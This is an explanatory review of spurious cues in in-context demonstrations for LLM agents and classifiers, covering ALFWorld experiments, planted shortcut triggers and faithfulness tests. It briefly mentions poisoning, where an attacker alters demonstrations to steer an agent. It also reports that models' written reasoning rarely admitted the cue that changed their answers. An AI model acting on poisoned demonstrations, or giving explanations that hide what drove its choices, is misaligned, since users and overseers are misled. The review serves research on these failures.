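# Spurious correlations in in-context learning for LLM agents: how task-specific details in demonstrations mislead actions

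## Demonstrations, agents and spurious cues

In-context learning adapts a large language model to a task using material in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. The material usually consists of demonstrations, which are worked examples. For instance, a user can sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable by pasting in a few labelled reviews, adding an unlabelled one, and letting the model write the missing label. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write such a prompt as ⟨x_1, y_1, …, x_k, y_k, x_test⟩, where each of the k inputs x_i is followed by its correct output y_i, and x_test is the input the model has to answer.

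Demonstrations serve the same purpose for agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation until the task ends, such as one that shops on a website or operates phone apps. A demonstration for an agent is usually a whole trajectory, which records the task, thoughts, actions and observations of one run in order. It contains a procedure that the agent can reuse, but also the object names, search order, command wording and outcome of an unrelated task, and the agent may act on those details. If going to the first cabinet leads to success in the demonstration only because of how that room was laid out, the correlation between that action and success is spurious and fails elsewhere.

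### The agent loop and the ReAct format

Most of the agents in this literature follow a format called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the ordinary agent loop. At step t the agent has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which lists the observations o and actions a so far. It picks its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. For an LLM agent, the policy is the language model plus some code. The code passes the context to the model as text, reads one action from the output, sends it to the environment (such as a website or a simulated house), appends the resulting observation to the text and calls the model again.

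ReAct lets the model write a thought in place of an action by expanding the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought adds a line to the context that later steps can use, such as a plan, a note that one part of the task is done, or a guess about where an object might be. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. For question answering, Yao and colleagues alternated thoughts and actions throughout. For long household tasks, they wrote thoughts at only a few points in the demonstrations and let the model decide when to write its own.

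The code released in *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) puts the demonstrations near the top of the prompt as plain text. The household prompt opens with a short instruction to interact with a household, followed by two full trajectories as examples, the words "Here is the task" and a description of the new room. When the model writes a line that begins with "think:", the program returns "OK." The program stops an unfinished task after 49 model outputs, including thoughts. The prompt doesn't mark which parts of the two examples the model should imitate and which it should ignore.

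As an agent works through a task, the record of its current run grows, while the demonstrations stay in the prompt unchanged. The model processes them again before every action, so a misleading detail in a demonstration can still affect its choices at step 30. Gupta and colleagues estimate that each additional trajectory adds on the order of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) over a task.

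### ALFWorld and the other benchmarks

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it as a text counterpart to ALFRED, a benchmark of the same chores in a visual simulator. The agent reads a goal and a list of the furniture in a room, then types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" or "open cabinet 2". It can see what a piece of furniture holds only after going to it, and it has to open closed containers to look inside. When a command fails or changes nothing, the game prints "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

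There are six task types. The standard test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not occur in the training set:

- put an object somewhere (24 tasks)
- examine an object under a lamp (18)
- clean an object and put it somewhere (31)
- heat an object and put it somewhere (23)
- cool an object and put it somewhere (21)
- put two objects of the same kind somewhere (17)

The usual measure is the success rate, the percentage of tasks completed. Some ALFWorld tasks take more than 50 steps even for an expert, so an early mistake can cause many later ones. Newer models do much better on ALFWorld than the models of 2022 did. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, completed 94.55% of 55 tasks using the ReAct format. When scores are this high, a misleading demonstration can change many individual actions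 with little effect on the success rate.

Four other benchmarks come up repeatedly. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that matches a written request. ScienceWorld is a text simulation in which the agent carries out elementary-school science experiments. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday errands, such as sending emails and making payments, by writing code that can call 457 functions across nine simulated apps.

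### One demonstration, line by line

One of the two demonstrations for simple placing tasks in Yao's code has the goal "put some spraybottle on toilet". It takes place in a bathroom with four cabinets, a countertop, two sinks, a toilet, a garbage can and several holders for towels and paper. The demonstration has two thoughts and six actions.

| Line of the demonstration | What transfers to another placing task | What belongs to this task only |
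|---|---|---|
| Goal: spraybottle on toilet | A goal names an object and a destination | The spraybottle, the toilet |
| Thought: list likely places, start with cabinet 1 | List likely places and check them one by one | Cabinets first, then countertop, toilet, sinks, garbage can |
| Go to cabinet 1; it holds a cloth, a soapbar and a soapbottle | If the object is missing, move on | That this cabinet lacks the object |
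| Go to cabinet 2; it is closed | Go to the next place on the list | That this cabinet is closed |
| Open cabinet 2; it holds a candle and spraybottle 2 | Open closed containers | That the second place searched is the right one |
| Take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2 | Take the object, with the number shown in the observation | The number 2 |
| Thought: the spraybottle is found, next comes the toilet | Compare progress with the goal | The two names |
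| Go to toilet 1 | Carry the object to the destination | The toilet |
| Put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1 | Place the object | The two names and numbers |

The middle column gives a four-part procedure: search, take, carry, place. The details in the right-hand column don't help in any other house, and some hardly helped in this one. The search of cabinet 1, for example, found nothing. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) gives a shorter solution that goes straight to cabinet 2 and also leaves out the step of opening the cabinet. An agent that starts every search at cabinet 1 because the demonstration did has copied a wasted step.

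Comparing two demonstrations partly separates task-specific details from general rules. The other placing example in Yao's code moves an apple to a side table. The agent starts at the fridge, goes through eight places and finds the apple in the garbage can. So the cabinet-first order was specific to spray bottles and bathrooms, and the general rule is to try likely places first. But the two examples also share accidental details. In both, the destination has the number 1, the goal calls for a single object, and the run ends as soon as the agent has put it down. Stopping there would be wrong if the current task asks for two objects.

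Command wording is a harder case. The game requires the form "put … in/on …", so an agent in the same game should copy it exactly, but the form may be wrong in another version of the interface. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent whose prompt lists ten permitted commands, including "put [object] on [object]" and "toggle [object]", where the ReAct demonstrations have "in/on" and "use". Wording therefore transfers only while the interface stays the same, and a demonstration doesn't indicate when the interface has changed.

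Researchers have tried to reduce the example to its reusable part. *StateFlow* (2024) shortens it to a plan: search for the spraybottle and take it, then go to the toilet and put it down. The shortened version still names the object and begins with cabinet 1. In one variant, Bhambri and colleagues went further and replaced the names in the thoughts with "the object" and "the desired location", but they left the actions and observations unchanged. A trajectory with every particular removed would no longer record an actual attempt at the task or show the agent what a valid command looks like.

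### A test for a spurious cue

In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the reusable part of a demonstration transferable knowledge, treat the task-specific rest as noise, and build this distinction into a causal graph. Every demonstration contains such noise, and the spraybottle is noise whether or not the model reacts to it. For behaviour, it matters whether the noise changes what the agent does, which can be defined by a test.

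Take a demonstration D and make a copy D′ that differs in one detail. Choose the detail so that the correct action in the current task is the same either way. The detail is a spurious cue if

P(A_t | H_t, D) ≠ P(A_t | H_t, D′).

The number of the current step is t. A_t is the agent's next action, which is random because the model gives some probability to several actions. H_t is the history, which consists of the current task and every thought, action and observation so far in the current run, but not the demonstrations. The vertical bar means "given". P is the probability that the model assigns to each action, with its weights and the rest of the prompt held constant. The formula means that changing one irrelevant detail shifts the choice of action, even though the model, task and situation stay the same.

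Suppose the current task is to put a soapbottle in a cabinet, and the agent has just picked up the soapbottle. The correct next action is to go to the cabinet. D is the spraybottle demonstration, with the toilet as destination. D′ is the same text with the countertop as destination wherever the toilet had that role. Say that under D the model gives 78% to the cabinet, 20% to the toilet and 2% to everything else, and under D′ it gives 96% to the cabinet, 2% to the toilet and 2% to everything else. Then the demonstrated destination is a spurious cue. Its size, as half the sum of the absolute differences, is ½(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

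A spurious cue does not always cause harm. Bhambri and colleagues print a prompt in which the spraybottle demonstration comes before the task "put some soapbottle in toilet", where an agent that simply copied the demonstration's destination would be right. A high success rate with closely matched demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the procedure.

The result also applies only to the model and history tested. A detail can influence the first step of a search but have no effect once the agent is holding the object. If the agent takes a different action under D′, all its later observations may differ too, so testing step 10 requires giving the model the same first nine steps under both demonstrations. Comparing two complete runs instead measures the combined effect of the cue and everything that followed from it.

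D′ must also remain a true record of a run in the current environment. If someone changes "put" to "deposit" throughout the demonstration but the game accepts only "put", the agent may well type "deposit", which would be a reasonable inference from false evidence. Wording counts as a spurious cue here when the prompt lists the valid commands elsewhere and the agent copies the demonstration's wording anyway.

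### Other reasons for a wrong action

An agent can go to the toilet with the soapbottle for reasons other than a spurious cue, such as chance. A model that samples its output may choose differently on two runs with an identical prompt, so the shift between D and D′ has to be larger than the shift between two runs of D. Yao's code avoids most of this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so that the model writes its most probable text. However, small shifts in probability then go undetected unless they change which action is most probable. In the soapbottle example, if a cue made the toilet only slightly more probable, the agent would still go to the cabinet under both demonstrations.

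For this reason, most studies compare success rates over many tasks instead of probabilities at one step, which introduces a different source of random error. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) used 134 tasks for their cheaper models and 60 for the expensive ones. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 4.3 points with 134 tasks and 6.5 points with 60, so a five-point gap between two prompts may be due to chance.

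Prompt length is another possible cause, since a long prompt can degrade a model's output whatever the text is about. Comparing one demonstration with none changes both length and content. An experiment can separate the two by holding length fixed, replacing either a detail with another of the same size or the whole demonstration with unrelated text of equal length. Verma and colleagues came close to this control when they replaced the thoughts in the demonstrations with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. The placebo appeared in the same places in the trajectory as the thoughts, but it was shorter than some of the text it replaced.

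A demonstration can also be wrong. In Yao's code, both examples for the lamp task end with a command to put the object down, but the recorded reply is that the lamp turns on, which does not fit the command. If an agent learns a useless last step from this, the remedy is to correct the record. The spraybottle trajectory can also mislead an agent, but it has no error to correct, since every line is valid and the goal is reached.

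In deliberate poisoning, an attacker writes or alters a demonstration to steer the agent. Poisoning differs from an accidental spurious cue in where the text came from, and the test gives the same result for both. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the demonstration and whether the induced action benefits someone, which comparing prompts cannot show.

### Which comparisons isolate the cue

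The simplest comparison is to run the agent with and without a demonstration, but this measures only the net effect. Gupta and colleagues found that one well-chosen trajectory raised an AppWorld agent's performance by 29 points over the same agent with none. The benefit of seeing the procedure outweighed the harm from task-specific details, but that harm could still have been considerable. Swapping whole demonstrations has a similar limit. Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories for each ALFWorld task type and made six prompts from the ordered pairs. The success rate of Google's PaLM-540B ranged from 48% to 71% across these prompts, so the choice and order of examples clearly mattered. However, the results don't show which detail was responsible, because objects, rooms, search lengths and order all changed at once.

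Editing a single detail is the comparison that matches the definition, but it is hard to do well. Verma and colleagues rightly edited only the demonstrations and left the current task and the simulator unchanged. In one variant they replaced object and place names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". In the prompt they print, the replacement also changed parts of longer words. Replacing "pot" with "saucepan" turned "potato" into "saucepanato", and the command "open" became "oballpointpen". If an agent fails with this prompt, the synonyms may have confused it, or it may have copied a command that does not exist.

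## Planted shortcuts in text classification

Text classification is the simplest setting for a spurious cue, because the model reads one prompt and writes one label. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted such cues in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the demonstrations that had one particular label, say "positive", and kept all labels correct. They then added the same trigger to test inputs with the other label. A model that has linked the trigger to "positive", instead of going by the content of the text, gets these inputs wrong.

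### What the triggers did

The triggers included letter strings like "cf", punctuation marks, common words, rare words like "solipsism", whole sentences, and a writing style, such as Shakespearean English. Tang and colleagues tested them on two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. In the main experiments, the prompt had four demonstrations, and the trigger came at the end of the text. The tasks were to label film reviews (two datasets) and product reviews, and to identify offensive social media posts.

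The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 63% to 22% on one set of film reviews when the trigger was a single common word. Guessing would give about 50%, so the trigger must have pulled the answers toward the wrong label. The table gives the results for OPT. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the four classification datasets. The last column is for a task in which the model has to copy a director's name out of a sentence about a film. In that task, the triggers surrounded the director's name in the demonstrations and an actor's name in the test.

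| Model | Accuracy without triggers (%) | Points lost, word trigger | Points lost, sentence trigger | Points lost, director's name, word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 6.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in both classification and extraction. Their results only partly support this. With the word trigger, the 13B model lost the most performance, but the 2.7B model lost less than the 1.3B model. The sentence trigger hurt all four models about equally, and on the director task the loss shrank as model size increased.

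Two control experiments strengthen the main result. When the trigger appeared only in the demonstrations, accuracy on ordinary reviews mostly changed by less than five points. When it appeared only in the test reviews, accuracy changed by less than four points. The large losses occurred only when the trigger appeared in both, so they came from a link the model learned from the demonstrations. The second control corresponds to D′ in the D and D′ test, because the test review keeps its trigger and only the demonstrations change.

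The trigger did the most harm at the end of the text and the least at random positions. Repeating it within a text increased the loss. Going from two demonstrations to eight generally reduced the loss, but choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary inputs did not. Oddly, a trigger in only one of eight demonstrations did more harm than a trigger in four.

### Two rules that fit equally well

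A few demonstrations rarely determine a single rule. Take these four, which are invented for the illustration, and a review to label:

| Review | Label | Rule 1: go by sentiment | Rule 2: "positive" if it ends in "Water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. Water | positive | positive | positive |
| The plot drags for two hours. | negative | negative | negative |
| I would gladly see it again. Water | positive | positive | positive |
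| None of the jokes work. | negative | negative | negative |
| A dull, lazy sequel. Water | ? | negative | positive |

Both rules predict all four example labels correctly, but they give different labels to the review being classified. A human reader prefers the first rule because they know what people usually want from a review classifier, which the four examples don't show.

By Bayes' rule, P(r | D), the probability of a rule r given demonstrations D, is proportional to P(D | r) · P(r), where P(r) is how plausible the rule was beforehand. Here P(D | r) is the same for both rules, so the demonstrations don't change the odds. If the sentiment rule was three times as plausible as the trigger rule beforehand, the trigger rule still has a probability of 25% after four such demonstrations, or after forty. A fifth demonstration would change the odds if it were a bad review that ends in "Water"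 and has the label "negative". If each rule allows for one wrong label in ten, this label has a probability of 0.9 under the sentiment rule and 0.1 under the trigger rule. The odds then go from 3:1 to 27:1 in favor of the sentiment rule, and the probability of the trigger rule drops to about 4%.

Real models only roughly behave like this. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind reduced the losses that Tang and colleagues measured, although on this account it should have made no difference.

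The starting preference P(r) can be measured. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as a review's sentiment and its final punctuation mark. They then counted which feature the models followed on 1,200 inputs where the two disagreed. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation, length or single words. So models don't always follow the shallow feature, and even in Tang's experiment OPT-13B got about 71% of the labels right with the word trigger. But on tasks with pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions preferred the intended task.

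Si and colleagues also compared ways of steering a model toward the intended feature. An explicit instruction raised the feature's use by 12.2 percentage points in the instruction-trained version but by only 1.6 in the original. Replacing half of the demonstrations with ones that broke the tie between features raised it by 9.4 points in the instruction-trained version, less than the instruction did, and by 12.9 in the original. Both gains from tie-breaking demonstrations are smaller than the Bayesian calculation would suggest.

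### Induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain a mechanism that would favour the trigger rule. Their attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes heads that complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, such a head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token.

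Suppose each label in the example above follows the word "Sentiment:". The prompt ends with "Water Sentiment:", and the same sequence occurs twice earlier, both times followed by "positive". An induction head that matches this sequence raises the probability of "positive", regardless of the review's content. This would also explain why triggers at the end of the text had the most harmful effect, since they are right next to the label.

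In-context learning depends on these heads, so removing them is not a remedy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking the matching pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) located induction heads in OPT-66B, a larger relative of the models that Tang and colleagues tested, and found that heads important for learning from demonstrations tended to score higher on pattern matching. None of these experiments traced the losses from planted triggers to induction heads, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

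### Hindsight Neglect

Unlike the artificial "Water" at the end of a review, the pattern in the Hindsight Neglect task could easily arise by accident. The task comes from a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The prompt contains ten demonstrations about bets. Each gives the odds, the stakes and the outcome, followed by a question about whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. But in all ten demonstrations the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so judging each bet by whether the person won gives the same answers.

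The two rules give different answers to the final question. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to win. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70, so the bet was a mistake, but following the pattern in the demonstrations gives "yes". As with the spraybottle trajectory, the demonstrations contain no error to correct.

Small models answered about at random. Accuracy fell below chance once models had used around 10^22 arithmetic operations in training. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the small models could detect neither rule, while the larger ones could detect the easy one and applied it consistently. Still larger models recovered. GPT-4 scored 100%, and Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found a fall and a recovery within Google's PaLM family:

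| Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect (%) | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Plus one solved test item, answer only | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| Plus one solved test item, with reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

The solved item in the lower rows is a complete problem, with its own ten bets and a final question where the outcome points to the wrong answer. It therefore distinguishes between the rules, but it did not help the 8B model without the reasoning. Writing out the reasoning shows which quantity to compute, and this helped models of every size. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only the easier task while the largest can ignore it, though they call this speculative.

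### Tests on later models

Newer models still followed accidental patterns, despite GPT-4's perfect score. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square next to the correct option in a series of easy multiple-choice demonstrations. In the test question, they put it next to an option that the model would not otherwise have chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the marked option 43.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, 15.2% for GPT-4o and 12.9% for DeepSeek R1. Adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed only 1% to 4% of answers. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't remove the effect.

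Some of these switches may not be mistakes. The square marked the correct answer in every demonstration, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes included the inference that the user wanted the marked option, which is a defensible guess about an ambiguous prompt. However, the written reasoning acknowledged the square in only 17% to 35% of switched answers from the three reasoning models, and in 3% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a detail in a demonstration affected its answer.

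### Training models to resist the cue

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a model could be trained to learn from examples without relying on their accidental patterns. They trained small transformers from scratch, mostly on numerical representations of images. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background (water or land) usually matched the bird. Ordinary training produced a model that ignored the examples in its context and relied on the background.

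To fix this, they shuffled the order of the input numbers differently for each training sequence, so that the model could not memorise the task and had to use the examples. They also scored the model only on queries where the background did not help predict the bird, although it was a good predictor in the examples. The resulting model beat standard methods when the background signal was strong, but it had learned to ignore one particular cue. When a model trained on the original images was tested on a stronger version of the background signal, it got every bird with the usual background right and every bird with the unusual one wrong. Training on many tasks with varied cues generalised better, until the added background signal reached about 40% of the strength of the image representation.

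Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to resist only one cue, a user who suggests an answer. This also reduced the effect of the black squares, measured as the increase in answers matching the cue, from 52 to 21 points. Part of that drop came from the extra training itself, since the effect fell to 34 points in a control model trained without any cues. On Hindsight Neglect, the effect fell from 34 to 25 points, compared with 33 for the control.

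*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four such methods on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four reduced the influence of the trained cue but helped less with other cues, including squares and wrongly labelled demonstrations. Cues that pointed to the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that pointed to a wrong one. This would be a serious drawback for demonstrations, because a model that gives all of them less weight also loses the procedure they teach.

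### From a label to an action

In a two-label task, any label the model copies is a valid answer, and any wrong answer must be the label that the trigger favours. An agent has many more possible outputs. It may copy a command for an object that doesn't exist in the current room, and its errors may have nothing to do with the demonstration. A drop in an agent's success rate is therefore weaker evidence of a spurious cue than a drop in accuracy was for Tang and colleagues, so one has to check whether the wrong action matches something in the demonstration.

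A cue can also affect some actions more than others. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learned a cue through reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead of from demonstrations. When a meaningless label had accompanied factual questions in training, its later appearance on maths problems caused many needless web searches. Similar cues attached to maths problems in training barely increased needless use of code on factual questions.

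An agent's environment replies to each action, so a message such as "Nothing happens" can alert the agent to a bad command and let it try another, whereas a classifier gets no second attempt. But an action that is valid but wrong can move the agent to the wrong place or use up steps, and the next decision starts from there. Since the demonstrations stay in the prompt, a detail that was harmless at one step can match a later situation and mislead the agent. The agent can also copy its own earlier turns, which accumulate in the prompt. If it stores its runs for later use, accidental patterns in them can carry over to new tasks.

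## Household tasks with mismatched demonstrations

In the original ReAct experiments on ALFWorld, both demonstrations always had the same task type as the current task, so the prompt for a heating task contained two heating examples. To test how much an agent's success depends on this match, Verma and colleagues edited the demonstrations in the ReAct prompts in several ways and compared success rates.

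Verma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 test tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, ten of each type, all at temperature zero. The experiments date from April and May 2024, so all four models are now old. The Claude models completed no tasks with the original prompt, so Verma and colleagues added an instruction to write one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. Because the prompts differ, comparing one model's results across conditions is safer than comparing different models.

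### The edits and their results

There were six edits to the content or choice of demonstrations:

- **Synonyms:** synonyms replace 36 names of objects and places.
- **New goal and repeats:** the destination differs from the one in the current task, and the agent revisits places it has already searched.
- **Shortest route:** the agent goes straight to the object, as if it knew where to look.
- **One mismatched:** the first demonstration shows another task type and the second matches.
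- **Both mismatched:** both demonstrations show another task type.
- **All six types:** six demonstrations, one of each type, with the matching one last.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last row comes from the published version of the study, for which Bhambri and colleagues reran GPT-4 in September 2024.

| Model | Original | Synonyms | New goal and repeats | Shortest route | One mismatched | Both mismatched | All six types |
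|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 | too long |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 16.6 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, second run | 26.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 |

When both demonstrations were mismatched, every model failed almost every task. Claude 3 Opus completed 4 of 60 tasks, down from 34, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

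Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The published version adds 95% confidence intervals, but their widths match a test with 100 tasks. For Claude 3 Opus with synonyms, the interval runs from 40.2% to 59.8%, while 60 tasks would give about 37% to 63%. The published version also gives GPT-3.5-Instruct a baseline of 50.7% instead of 44.7%, a difference of eight tasks. A change of less than ten points in the table is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

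By this standard, synonyms had no clear effect on GPT-3.5-Instruct or Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance collapsed, but the corrupted "open" command may be responsible. Checking this would require repeating the test with "open" intact.

The edit with a new goal and repeated actions comes closest to testing whether the demonstrated destination acts as a spurious cue. If an agent owed much of its success to copying a destination that happened to be right, its success rate should fall when that destination no longer matches the task. Three models' success rates barely changed, and Claude 3 Opus completed six fewer tasks. However, success rates would not show a milder effect, because an agent that copied the pointless second visits could still finish within the limit of 49 outputs.

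With demonstrations that took the shortest route, GPT-4 completed about twice as many tasks in both runs, while the other models lost between 5 and 13 points. These demonstrations contain no failed searches, so they don't show what to do after one. GPT-4 evidently didn't need such an example. It may have benefited from the shorter prompt or from having fewer irrelevant places to copy, but no experiment separated these explanations.

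Including demonstrations of all six task types did little harm to the three models that could fit them into their context. Five of the six demonstrations were then irrelevant, which should have hurt performance if mismatched text were harmful in itself. But the order was favourable, because Verma and colleagues tried several positions for the matching demonstration with GPT-3.5-Turbo and used the best one, which was at the end of the prompt.

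### Placebo thoughts

Other edits changed only the thoughts in the demonstrations. Replacing them with the placebo about taking a deep breath left GPT-3.5-Turbo at 30% and GPT-3.5-Instruct at 41%, both close to their baselines, and raised GPT-4 from 23.3% to 36.6%. The content of the thoughts mattered a great deal only for Claude 3 Opus, which fell from 56.6% to 30%.

Verma and colleagues also gathered all the thoughts into one plan at the start of each demonstration. This raised the scores of the three OpenAI models by 17 to 20 points and lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by about 7. Adding two failed commands to each demonstration, with the reply "Nothing happens", raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 43.3% and GPT-4's to 50%, possibly because such demonstrations also show how to recover from an error. The researchers did not test this explanation.

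The published version includes a control that uses the same demonstrations without their thoughts. GPT-4 completed 70% of the tasks in this control, compared with 26.7% in the ReAct format, so its low baseline reflects difficulty with the format more than with household chores. The GPT-3.5 models had a related problem. Directly after a thought, 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's actions and 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's were invalid.

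Thoughts help some models. Yao and colleagues found that PaLM-540B did better with thoughts under all six of their prompts. Claude 3 Opus scored 56.6% with thoughts and 43.3% without. When Zhou and colleagues removed the thoughts, Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 83.6% to 76.4%, while models trained to reason before answering often scored about the same. Planning at the start doesn't help consistently either. In *ReflAct* (2025), it was about as good as ReAct or slightly better with GPT-4o, but worse with a small Llama model, which tended to lose track of the plan.

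For the models that did well with placebo thoughts, most of a demonstration's value must lie in its actions and observations.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from the demonstrations and do not reason. In their view, an agent succeeds when the prompt contains a closely matching demonstration to imitate. ALFWorld's task types share up to 80% of their actions, so an agent that understood the game should also succeed when the demonstrations show another type.

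The collapse with two mismatched demonstrations fits this account, and so does the mild effect of including all six types, since the agent still had a matching example to imitate. The synonym results fit less well. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus had to type "cabinet" after reading demonstrations that used "cupboard", so they were at least adapting the example to the names in the current room. GPT-4's improvement with shortest routes also fits poorly, because the agent had to search without an example of searching to imitate.

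Part of the disagreement is about terminology. If an agent finds a relevant demonstration, keeps its four-part procedure and fills in new names, its success rate is the same whether we call this retrieval or simple reasoning.

ALFWorld is also a poor test of reasoning. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed search order, combined with one observed fact about each piece of furniture, is enough to solve the game. An agent could therefore score well by following a routine. A low score is weak evidence that an agent cannot reason if the prompt left out information the agent could not infer, as the mismatched prompts did.

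### Missing help or active misleading

A mismatched demonstration can lower an agent's success rate without any spurious cue, by taking the place of useful information. It can also contain spurious cues, which are details that lead the agent to a wrong action it would not otherwise have taken.

Let s_match be the success rate with matching demonstrations, s_mis the rate with mismatched ones, and s_none the rate with none. The total drop is then

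s_match − s_mis = (s_match − s_none) + (s_none − s_mis).

The first bracket is the help that the agent loses, and the second is the net harm of mismatched demonstrations compared with no demonstrations. For Claude 3 Opus the total drop is 50 points, but Verma and colleagues did not test the models without demonstrations, so s_none is unknown. If s_none was 5%, almost the whole drop came from lost help, whereas if it was 40%, most of the drop came from misleading text.

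There is good reason to think that s_none was low. The prompt had no list of commands, so the agent could learn the required wording only from the demonstrations. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes an ALFWorld agent that relies on its demonstrations for the commands in the same way. For the mismatched prompts, Verma and colleagues chose the replacement types arbitrarily, as follows:

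| Current task | Both demonstrations show | What the demonstrations lack |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examining an object under a lamp | An object successfully put in place |
| Clean and put | Cooling and putting | The command for cleaning |
| Heat and put | Putting | The command for heating |
| Cool and put | Putting two objects | The command for cooling |
| Examine under a lamp | Cleaning and putting | The command for using the lamp |
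| Put two objects | Heating and putting | No command, only a plan for two objects |

Only the two-object tasks, 17 of the 134, have demonstrations with working examples of every necessary command. In the other task types, the agent had to guess at least one command, and the game's only response to a wrong guess is "Nothing happens". The actions that the task types share don't help much if the agent can't complete the task without the missing command.

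The extra instruction for Claude added to the difficulty because its example of a correct action was "pick up apple", while the demonstrations use the form "take apple 3 from garbagecan 1".

Bhambri and colleagues print the thoughts of an agent that failed to put a pencil on a shelf after seeing two demonstrations with lamps. The agent planned to find the pencil and take it to a shelf, found it on a desk, and then tried one shelf after another. It concluded that there was nowhere to put the pencil and that no household members were available to help. The excerpt doesn't show the agent looking for a lamp, which one would expect it to do if it were copying the demonstrated task. Its plan was right, but it got stuck at the step that the demonstrations didn't cover. However, an agent with the original, matching prompt failed the same task in a similar way, so the mismatch may not have caused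 the failure.

### Tests with the necessary commands in the prompt

The prompt with one mismatched demonstration still contains every necessary command, so missing wording can't explain a failure there. Three of the four models changed by less than seven points with this prompt, which suggests that an irrelevant demonstration next to a relevant one seldom misled them. GPT-3.5-Instruct dropped from 44.7% to 17.9%, but the mismatched demonstration had replaced one of its two matching ones. A test with a single matching demonstration would be needed to tell whether the loss of one or the addition of the other caused the drop.

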